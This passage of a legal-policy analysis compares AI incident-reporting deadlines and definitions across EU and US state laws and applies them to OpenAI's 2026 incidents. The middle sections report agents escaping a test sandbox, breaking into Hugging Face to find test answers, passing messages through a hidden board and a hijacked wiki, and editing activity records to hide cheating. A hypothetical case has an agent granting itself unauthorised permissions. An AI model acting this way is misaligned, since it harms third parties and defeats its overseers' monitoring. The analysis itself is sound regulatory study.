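The same limitation weakens the shortest deadline in the three state laws. When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the event must already be a critical safety incident. If a developer learns on Monday that thieves plan to use its stolen model in an attack on Wednesday, the provision does not require it to warn anyone, because the theft has not yet injured anybody. The provision helps mainly when a first injury has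 occurred and more are likely.

| Law | When the clock starts | Time for the first report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awareness of the incident; immediate report once a causal link is reasonably likely, or suspected after a death | At most 2 days (infrastructure, widespread infringement), 10 days (death) or 15 days (other harms) | Complete report if the first was incomplete; no fixed date |
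| EU Code of Practice | Awareness | 2 days (infrastructure), 5 days (cybersecurity breach), 10 days (death) or 15 days (other harms) | Update every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Optional amendment |
| New York, from 2027 | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Optional amendment |
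| Illinois, from 2027 | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Optional amendment |

### First notices and final reports

A company that has to report within two days will seldom understand what went wrong. Under staged reporting, it gives a few facts early and an explanation later. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report for this reason.

The Code of Practice has the most detailed stages. According to act legal, the first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the provider's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The provider gives what it knows and records what is missing. Root cause analysis can follow later, as can any patterns the provider found in its monitoring, including data on near misses. The provider may group several similar incidents in one report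 if it meets the deadline for the earliest.

The final report is due 60 days after the incident is "resolved". The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an incident as resolved when the provider has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The provider largely controls when that happens, and there is no outer limit. A provider still working on a fix after a year must send the AI Office about thirteen updates in that time, but no final report. Because the final report can be delayed this way, data on near misses may arrive last.

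In the three states, the first report may be the only one. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting form will also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. California could receive a two-sentence account on day 15 and never learn the cause unless an official asked.

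How much a first report should explain is disputed. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template has only open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, while the OECD's framework uses detailed categories of cause from the start. They warn that open questions can produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. The Commission's approach seems better suited to a two-day deadline, since a provider that must choose a cause that soon will often guess.

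Companies may also fear that an early report will count against them. The Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Article 73 gives providers a more practical reason to report early, because while investigating they may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect later findings about the causes until they have told the authorities. Once an authority receives the report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures.

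### Clocks outside AI

Data protection law has used an awareness clock for years. HSF Kramer stresses that the GDPR's 72 hours start when a company becomes aware of a breach, not when it finishes investigating, and that the company can supply information in phases. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, considers a company aware once the company is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and allows a short investigation before that point. The Commission has proposed extending the 72 hours to 96, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

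NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors such as energy and transport, requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The UK's cybersecurity bill would require a light notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to the UK government's *Incident reporting*.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, sets the shortest deadline. A firm must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

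Under a 2023 rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a listed company must publish a notice about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The clock starts at this decision partly because the rule exists to inform investors. A company often cannot judge the financial effect of an attack on the day it discovers the intruder, and a premature notice could mislead the market. An authority that needs to warn the public has much less reason to wait for that judgement.

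### Why companies gain from deciding slowly

Suppose a company notices an incident on a Monday and then has to classify it. Under the GDPR, the report is due on Thursday however long the classification takes. Under a pure decision clock like the SEC's, the report is due four business days after the company decides, so a company that takes forty days to decide can still meet the deadline.

A company can delay classifying an incident without anyone acting in bad faith. Lawyers can always ask for another log file or another outside expert's opinion, and each request is reasonable. Meanwhile the company avoids bad publicity and may fix the fault before it has to tell anyone. A short deadline can make the delay worse, because if the company has only four hours to report after classification, its staff will want the whole report ready before they let anyone classify the incident.

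Lawmakers have several ways to counter delays in deciding whether an incident must be reported. The SEC, for example, requires companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. If a board committee makes the decision, the company may not deliberately postpone the committee's meeting. This rule bans obvious stalling, but the SEC can enforce it only afterwards, by estimating how long an honest decision would have taken.

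An outer limit counted from awareness, as in Article 73, is easier to check because the authority needs only two dates. DORA's outer limit has a gap, because a firm that classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours gets four hours from that decision to report it. The exception makes sense for incidents that start small and grow, but it also protects a firm that took too long to classify, unless the supervisor can show that the incident was major from the beginning. New York and Illinois reach a result similar to an outer limit by starting the clock when a firm has facts that would convince a reasonable person that an incident occurred.

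Provisional reports remove a company's best reason for waiting, which is that it doesn't know enough yet. The drawback is that some will concern incidents that turn out to be minor or unrelated to AI. DORA handles this by letting firms withdraw the "major" label later. If the definition is as narrow as California's, a few withdrawn notices a year would be a modest burden for a small office that receives AI reports.

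Even under a strict awareness clock, a company that does not look for problems becomes aware of fewer of them, so laws also need to impose duties to monitor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to build a detection and reporting process that can meet the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines. The advice is sensible, although developers face no penalty under the Illinois clock for detecting an incident slowly.

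### One incident on every clock

The following hypothetical case involves all of these reporting clocks. In early 2028, a frontier developer that has signed the Code of Practice sells an AI agent that assesses applicants for health insurance, a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. One customer is the Irish subsidiary of an insurance group listed in New York.

On Wednesday 1 March, the agent gives itself unauthorised permissions and starts marking thousands of existing customers as uninsured. On 3 March, a clinic postpones a woman's heart operation because her cover appears to have lapsed. The insurer notices the false records on the morning of Monday 6 March, shuts down the agent and tells the developer. At 3 p.m. that day, the insurer classifies the incident as major under DORA, and on 13 March the parent group decides that the incident is material for investors.

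The woman has a heart attack on 20 March while waiting for a new date. On 3 April, the clinic tells the insurer what happened, and the insurer tells the developer the same day. On 12 April, the developer's lawyers conclude that the agent's conduct was a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

| Rule | Who reports | Clock starts | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Insurer | 6 March, 3 p.m. (classification) | 6 March, 7 p.m. |
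| GDPR | Insurer | 6 March (awareness) | 9 March |
| SEC rule | Insurance group | 13 March (decision) | 17 March |
| New York and Illinois | Developer | 3 April (facts) | 6 April |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developer | 3 April (awareness of the harm) | Immediately, and by 18 April at the latest |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | 3 April (awareness of the harm) | 18 April |
| California | Developer | 3 April, or 12 April if "discovering" means deciding | 18 or 27 April |

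The financial supervisor, the data protection authority and any investor who reads company notices would know about the false records before the woman fell ill. The three states would learn of them at least seventeen days after her heart attack. Because the clock starts 33 days after the event, New York's three-day deadline puts the report on day 36, only 12 days earlier than California's 15-day deadline. Cutting New York's deadline to 24 hours would save two more days.

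EU authorities might receive a report sooner. They could argue that thousands of falsified records were already a large-scale infringement of data protection rights, and thus a serious incident before anyone was injured. The Article 73 reporting period would then run from 6 March to 21 March. The state laws provide no similar basis for an earlier report, although the developer had known since 6 March that its agent could escape its limits, and other insurers may have been using the same agent. If California's 15-day clock had started on 6 March, a report would have been due on 21 March, sixteen days before the one due under New York's 72-hour limit.

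## The definitions applied to OpenAI's 2026 incidents

Two incidents involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show how these definitions apply in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In early September, news reports revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German wiki in May. Nobody appears to have been injured in either case. California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion, while experts on EU law disagree about whether the company had to report it under EU rules. OpenAI told the European Commission about both incidents.

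### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment without internet access, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, although nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI (2026), the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released, and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. The prototype did most of the damage.

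The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published after its investigation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents, which OpenAI had not allowed |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices such messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
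| 9 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, and enter its servers on 11 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 and 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the incident at Black Hat, a security conference |
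| 10 August | Two committees of the California Assembly hold a hearing |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, publish an independent one |

The known damage was modest. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face was still checking whether customers' data was affected. At the August hearing, OpenAI's witness said the company had found no evidence of broad access to that data.

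### California's categories that require harm

Three of California's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The kind involving stolen model weights does not apply, because OpenAI's account describes the theft of credentials and data but not of weights.

Loss of control best fits the incident in ordinary language, but that category requires an injury. If the intrusion into Hugging Face had caused even a broken finger, OpenAI might have had to report it. The meaning of "loss of control" is also open to argument. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, says that the term has technical and legal meanings and that the company considers several factors, such as whether the model was pursuing the objective it received and whether people could contain it. OpenAI could argue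 that agents looking for test answers were still pursuing their objective, although few people would say that the company had them under control on 12 July.

The remaining harm category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct fits part of the definition, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the known damage was far below the act's thresholds. On a looser reading, a catastrophic risk can materialise without causing catastrophic harm. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report only if this attack could foreseeably have caused harm on that scale, which would be hard to show because the attack was aimed at getting the answers to a test.

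### The deception category

The fourth category, deception of the developer, has no harm threshold, but an event must meet every part of its definition. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared each part with the facts known in July. They thought the incident might meet one or more parts but doubted that it met them all.

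Whether the agents deceived OpenAI depends on what counts as deception. They bypassed the company's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information, which may qualify. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The exemption for evaluations probably does not apply, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, and as Arnold and Llerena note, it does not seem to have planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* read the exemption too broadly when it reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI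 was running. Some of the forbidden communication also began in training runs in May, and a training run is not obviously an evaluation.

Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet. Better hacking skills make an AI agent more dangerous, but most improvements in a model's abilities do too, so skill alone can't be the test. An intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is also far from the mass casualties described in the act.

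OpenAI's later statements support both sides of this question. The company called the incident a "warning shot", kept its largest planned training run on hold, and wrote that models were reaching a level of capability that could allow a real loss of control. A regulator could cite this as evidence of increased risk. In its defence, OpenAI could cite its withdrawal of the prototype and later tests showing that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. The act does not define a baseline for the increase. The incident probably revealed a greater risk than experts believed in June, but it may have revealed little increase over the risk from the models customers use.

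### What the state said and when

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, who heads the homeland security division of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He acknowledged that the state knew of this incident and similar ones at other companies from voluntary public disclosures. Lindsay testified that he could not yet classify the incident definitively in legal or policy terms because OpenAI was still finishing its investigation. The state therefore took a public position before OpenAI did, although the act leaves the first decision to the developer.

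The discussion at the hearing was almost entirely about harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow about the size of the developer, death or injury to 50 people, and $1 billion in damage. She had earlier suggested that even a loss of control must foreseeably lead to harm on that scale, a stricter test than the act's. The briefing paper for the hearing, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also describes reportable incidents only by death, injury and damage. Neither Bauer-Kahan nor Snow mentioned deception, the one category that could have applied. Snow said that his office was working with OpenAI on the incident, so it may have considered deception in private.

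Some of the evidence on that category was not yet public when Snow spoke. OpenAI had revealed on 5 August that the agents coordinated through a hidden message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the findings of METR and Redwood Research came out on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow's remarks. According to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents tried to alter records of their own activity so that their cheating would look legitimate, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

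These findings make the argument for deception much stronger but don't settle it. Records of agents' actions are part of a developer's monitoring, and an agent that falsifies them is using a deceptive technique in the ordinary sense. But the agents were mostly trying to fool the software that scored the test. If deceiving OpenAI's software counts as deceiving OpenAI, this part of the definition is probably met. If the act requires an attempt to mislead people, only a few of the agents' actions might qualify. The act doesn't specify which reading applies, and under either one the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would still apply.

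The office does not seem to have changed its view after the new findings. In September, its spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the act, and the limit is reasonable, but it does not explain why an attack that a developer's own models carried out, and partly tried to conceal, falls outside the category for deception.

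Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September he was more critical, telling Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because several things could trigger its requirements. Bauer-Kahan had already said at the hearing that the act left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents of this kind, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

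### The dispute in the EU

Before applying the EU definition, lawyers must establish whether the AI Act covered the tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of general-purpose models that are on the market.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty, both because the affected model was unreleased and because the evaluation was internal. He regards this as a structural gap, since companies run the most demanding tests of a model's abilities before releasing it. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

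Bastians and Herbosch take the opposite view. Their conclusion that the incident was reportable fits several facts that count against the exemption.

The most important fact is that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, so testing it was not testing "before" release. Greenblatt estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, and OpenAI says that Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Because the Act covers harm that a system causes indirectly, even this small part in the intrusion might be enough to meet the definition. But a model that was never on the market did most of the damage.

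The Commission may not accept that the prototype was off the market either. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use of a model, including tests like OpenAI's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. If internal use counts, the exemption ends much earlier than Küsters assumes, and the duty under Article 55 could apply to a model that customers never see. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that a case-by-case approach does not give companies enough legal certainty.

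The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. This is a sensible reading of the exemption's purpose, but the text is less clear. OpenAI did not intend to test its models on Hugging Face, so a court would have to decide whether an accidental escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

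Even if the Act applied, the intrusion would have to qualify as a serious incident. It killed nobody, and there is no sign that it seriously harmed anyone's health, irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure or damaged the environment. It may have infringed data protection rights, but under the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems, the infringement would have to be large in scale. Harm to Hugging Face's property is more likely to qualify, although the company contained the intrusion within days.

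The incident is much easier to classify under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, because the Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and the agents compromised both OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. However, the Code doesn't determine whether Article 2(8) excludes the tests. A duty to report seems somewhat more likely than not, mainly because a released model was involved. A provider whose unreleased model acted alone would have a good argument against such a duty.

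OpenAI's decision to notify the Commission does not resolve the dispute. According to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had found similar intrusions in its own tests, both informed them before going public. The newspaper describes these briefings as voluntary. A company might brief a regulator because it thinks the law requires it, or because it doesn't want the regulator to learn the news from the press. The Commission also could not fine such providers until 2 August, so OpenAI risked no immediate fine by staying silent in July.

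Notification also gave the authorities less information than a full investigation would have. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. METR and Redwood Research could investigate because OpenAI agreed. Under the agreement, they did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation were, and nearly all the data covered 7 to 13 July.

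### Where the time went

The delay in detecting the intrusion was fairly short. Agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion by the 16th. OpenAI received its alert on the 19th and linked it to the intrusion on the 20th, nine days after the agents got in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion if it had been running on these tests.

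Most of the lost time came earlier, and accounts of it have changed. After the Black Hat talk on 5 August, Küsters wrote that the outage in early July had revealed the agents' communication about two months after it began. On that account, the whole period was detection delay. OpenAI's report of 26 August dated the first observation to late May, about two weeks after the first message. On this account, OpenAI noticed the behaviour fairly quickly but took about eight weeks to understand its significance.

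OpenAI says that during those weeks the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the outage as a security fault in one piece of software, rebuilt that software and let the tests resume. The company accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

This is classification delay in a broad sense, since people had seen the behaviour but not recognised what kind of event it was. In the legal sense, the delay in California never began. Nothing that OpenAI saw in May had injured anyone, so the company had little reason to compare it with the state's definition. Only the deception category might have given it a reason, and a team that saw agents leaving messages for one another would not necessarily have considered that deception.

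If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, and if it was reportable in California, the 15-day reporting deadline was 4 August. Six days later, Lindsay told legislators that the company could not yet classify the incident. Lindsay said the investigators had billions of agent actions to review, which may explain the delay.

In the EU, classification hardly delayed the notice. The Code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI informed the Commission by 21 July, one day after it made the connection. Starting the five days earlier would have mattered more. If the breach of OpenAI's own systems that it began investigating on 5 July was already serious enough, and if the Act covered it, a report would have been due by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. It is doubtful that OpenAI was "aware" of such a breach on 5 July, since the people in charge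 did not yet understand what the agents had done.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents occupied the site for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts. Reuters linked the takeover to OpenAI on 4 September. The company confirmed it the next day and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that the models acted in ways their developer did not intend.

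None of California's harm categories applies, because the agents injured nobody and stole nothing. The deception category also fits poorly, because agents that communicate on an outside website avoid their developer's attention without necessarily giving anyone a false impression. Even if this counted as deception, eighteen thousand posts on an abandoned wiki would be weak evidence of a materially increased risk of mass casualties. Mission Local reports that the California act did not cover the wiki incident either.

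The harm is almost as hard to identify under EU law. The wiki's owner lost control of a site that nobody was using, and TNW notes that no one has demonstrated measurable harm. Any damage to the site would probably not count as serious under the Commission's draft guidance. The takeover might count as a cybersecurity breach under the Code, but a small intrusion into somebody else's website may not be serious enough. It is also unclear whether the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had placed on the market, which again raises the question of whether the testing exemption applies.

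OpenAI nevertheless filed an incident report with the Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, and TNW found no explanation of which obligation it was meant to satisfy. OpenAI may have filed it out of caution after the Hugging Face incident. The filing shows that a provider can report an event with no demonstrable harm, but not that other providers would have to.

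The wiki case has a long detection delay. The agents arrived in May, and outside researchers found the takeover after monitoring at OpenAI and the AI Office had missed it. Even a strict awareness clock could not start until OpenAI knew about the agents. The length of the delay is unknown because neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said when the company first learned of the takeover.

Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly. If OpenAI told the Commission only in September, those weeks were a second delay, during which it could have been deciding whether the event was reportable. That delay would have exceeded the Code's five-day limit and probably its 15-day limit. If OpenAI reported as soon as its leaders knew, there was almost no classification delay. The date that Regnier withheld would show which of these happened.

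## Harms that stay below the threshold one by one

The 18,000 posts on the German wiki are one incident by almost any way of counting, because one company's agents wrote them all in one place. Counting is harder when thousands of people each do a little harm with the same AI system. Around New Year 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photos or put them in sexual poses. An authority could count each image, each person shown, or the whole episode as one incident.

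Databases already handle such cases inconsistently. The OECD's monitor has two entries for the same episode, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), which covers about 3 million of the images, and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries covering two cases for 2024, and twelve entries covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases for 2025. The 2025 case count is so much higher because a few entries described whole groups of users.

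In a database this is a nuisance. In a reporting duty, the choice of unit can decide whether anyone has to report at all.

### What "a single incident" leaves out

Under the state laws, the casualties or damage that define a catastrophic risk must come from "a single incident". Suppose a frontier model gives thirty people the same expert help with a chemical weapon over four months, and each of them seriously injures three others. Ninety people are hurt, but each attack is far below the threshold of more than 50, so the developer probably has nothing to report. A lawyer could argue that the fault in the model's safeguards was the single incident. That argument is weaker because the California legislature removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill, and Gomez and colleagues point out that the act has no rule for adding incidents together.

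EU law has less need of a rule for combining harms, because serious harm to one person is enough, but a gap remains for harms that are slight for each person. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists spotting harmful patterns among the aims of the reporting duty. Its test for fundamental rights does combine effects across people, since the infringement must be large in scale, and under a footnote, providers should consider the scale of any harm when they judge its seriousness. But its definitions don't explain which events to count together, or over what period.

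The Act's "widespread infringement" comes closer to an aggregation rule. One version of it covers an operator that harms people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. However, the draft requires a widespread infringement to be a serious incident as well, so many small breaches in several countries are not reportable just because they are widespread.

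### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested how much this matters. They designed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, which is a higher bar than a report to one authority, and then walked ten documented cases through them. From 27 candidates, drawn from AI laws and from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety, they kept eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

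1. AI was a cause of the incident, with a stated level of confidence.
2. No existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, applies.
3. The incident involves help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control, any of which justifies immediate escalation.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents in a set period, in which case the assessor judges them as a group.
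5. It has caused a recognised kind of harm, at Level 4 ("severe") or Level 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale.
6. Containing it requires countries to work together.
7. It has done permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries.

Assessors escalate an incident if it meets the third criterion or combines severe harm with spread across borders. They issue an alert (an offer of support or information) for informative near misses and less severe cross-border cases, and discard the rest.

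| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate |
| An AI-agent platform, Moltbook, left 1.5 million access tokens exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of mental-health crisis | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
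| Alleged ricin plot in India, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI models to learn | Escalate |

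Five incidents were serious enough to escalate, two led to an alert and three dropped out. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the spying campaign. The Grok and mental-health cases qualified only because the fourth criterion let the assessors treat thousands of small events as one.

Even then, the result is less certain than the table suggests. The paper reports that both cases passed the severity test once the assessors grouped the events, but that neither met the scale's written description of Level 4 in any one category of harm. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine those scores. The assessors seem to have escalated the cases partly because governments had treated the harm as severe, and a company applying the scale to itself might not do the same.

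From the exercise, Gomez and colleagues identified four design patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer may see the theft of its weights but never see what the thieves do with them.
- **Assessing each incident alone.** Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act sets out how to combine small harms with a common cause.
- **Thresholds that nobody can test in practice.** To apply the EU's rights criterion, a developer has to list the relevant legal obligations and decide which of its own data would show a breach. SB 53's figures are easy to test, but they miss, for example, a breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people.
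- **Treating a continuing condition as an event.** Some harms have no start, no end and no single incident to report.

The test covered only ten cases, and other assessors might have judged them differently. The team also applied its own criteria to the cases, not those of the EU Act or SB 53, so its conclusions about the laws rest on comparing texts. This comparison is enough to establish that the laws lack an aggregation rule, but not to estimate how many incidents the laws miss.

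### The figures for Grok and ChatGPT

Gomez and colleagues attribute a figure of about 6,700 non-consensual Grok images an hour "at peak" to the research group AI Forensics, but it comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh. Her count, published in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), covered "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, so the figure is a one-day average. The next five largest sites for such images averaged 79 an hour, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

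Other estimates support this scale. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, and that at least 1.8 million of them were probably sexualised images of women. That averages more than 8,000 sexualised images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated about 3 million, including some 23,000 of children, by extrapolating from a sample of 20,000 images.

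No number of these images would reach California's threshold, because the act covers deaths, serious injuries and damage to property. An aggregation rule can only add up harms that the definition covers.

The ChatGPT case has a different problem, which is that its user count is too low. Gomez and colleagues write that around 500,000 weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. Their source, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculates that 0.07 percent of OpenAI's reported 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people. By the same method, 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million.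 The groups overlap, so the combined total is between 1.2 million and 1.76 million, more than twice the figure in the stress test.

These are counts of people in distress, not of people ChatGPT harmed. Such symptoms occur in every population, and OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can shift the estimates considerably. It is usually impossible to know whether a particular user's crisis would have happened without the chatbot. Requiring a report for each case would therefore produce more than a million reports a week, few of which could establish a cause.

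### Adding incidents together

Financial regulation already has a rule for adding up small incidents. Under DORA, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds that make an incident "major" and therefore reportable. The main ones are:

- more than 10 percent of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours' downtime in a critical service
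- an impact in two or more member states
- costs and losses above €100,000.

Data losses and damage to the firm's reputation also have thresholds. An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets at least two thresholds, but a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses does not need to meet a second one.

Incidents that individually fall short of the test for a major incident count together as one if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the test. Firms must check for such patterns every month, although the smallest are exempt. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

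Suppose 600,000 people use a bank's app, a critical service. The same software fault locks out different customers on three occasions, for half an hour each time, and no other threshold is relevant.

| Failure | Customers locked out | Cost | Customers so far | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30,000 | €40,000 | 30,000 (5%) | €40,000 |
| March | 35,000 | €45,000 | 65,000 (10.8%) | €85,000 |
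| May | 25,000 | €30,000 | 90,000 (15%) | €115,000 |

None of the three failures is major alone. Their total passes the client threshold by March and the cost threshold in May, so the bank must report all three as one major incident, and a supervisor learns of the fault.

The EU has since written the same six-month rule into its cybersecurity law (European Commission, *Article 4 Recurring incidents*, 2024). The burden on supervisors looks manageable so far. Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents of all kinds in 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents*, 2026).

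An AI version would need a countable unit and a definition of a shared cause. If a law counted people whom an AI system had sexualised without their consent, and used DORA's figure of 100,000, Grok would have reached it in about 15 hours at the rate Oh measured. The real time would have been longer, because this estimate assumes a different person in every image and users often altered the same photo repeatedly. Gomez and colleagues define a shared cause as a common technical fault, capability or context, each with its own time window. The Grok images share a capability, although thousands of unconnected users asked for them.

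The rule works in finance because a bank sees all its own failures. When several companies' chatbots cause the same harm, no single company can see the whole pattern, so someone would have to combine their data.

### When a change in the rate is the trigger

Aggregation doesn't help much when a harm is ongoing, because the total passes any threshold and then stays above it. Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring* for these cases. Banks already track fraud this way. They expect a certain level of loss and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm.

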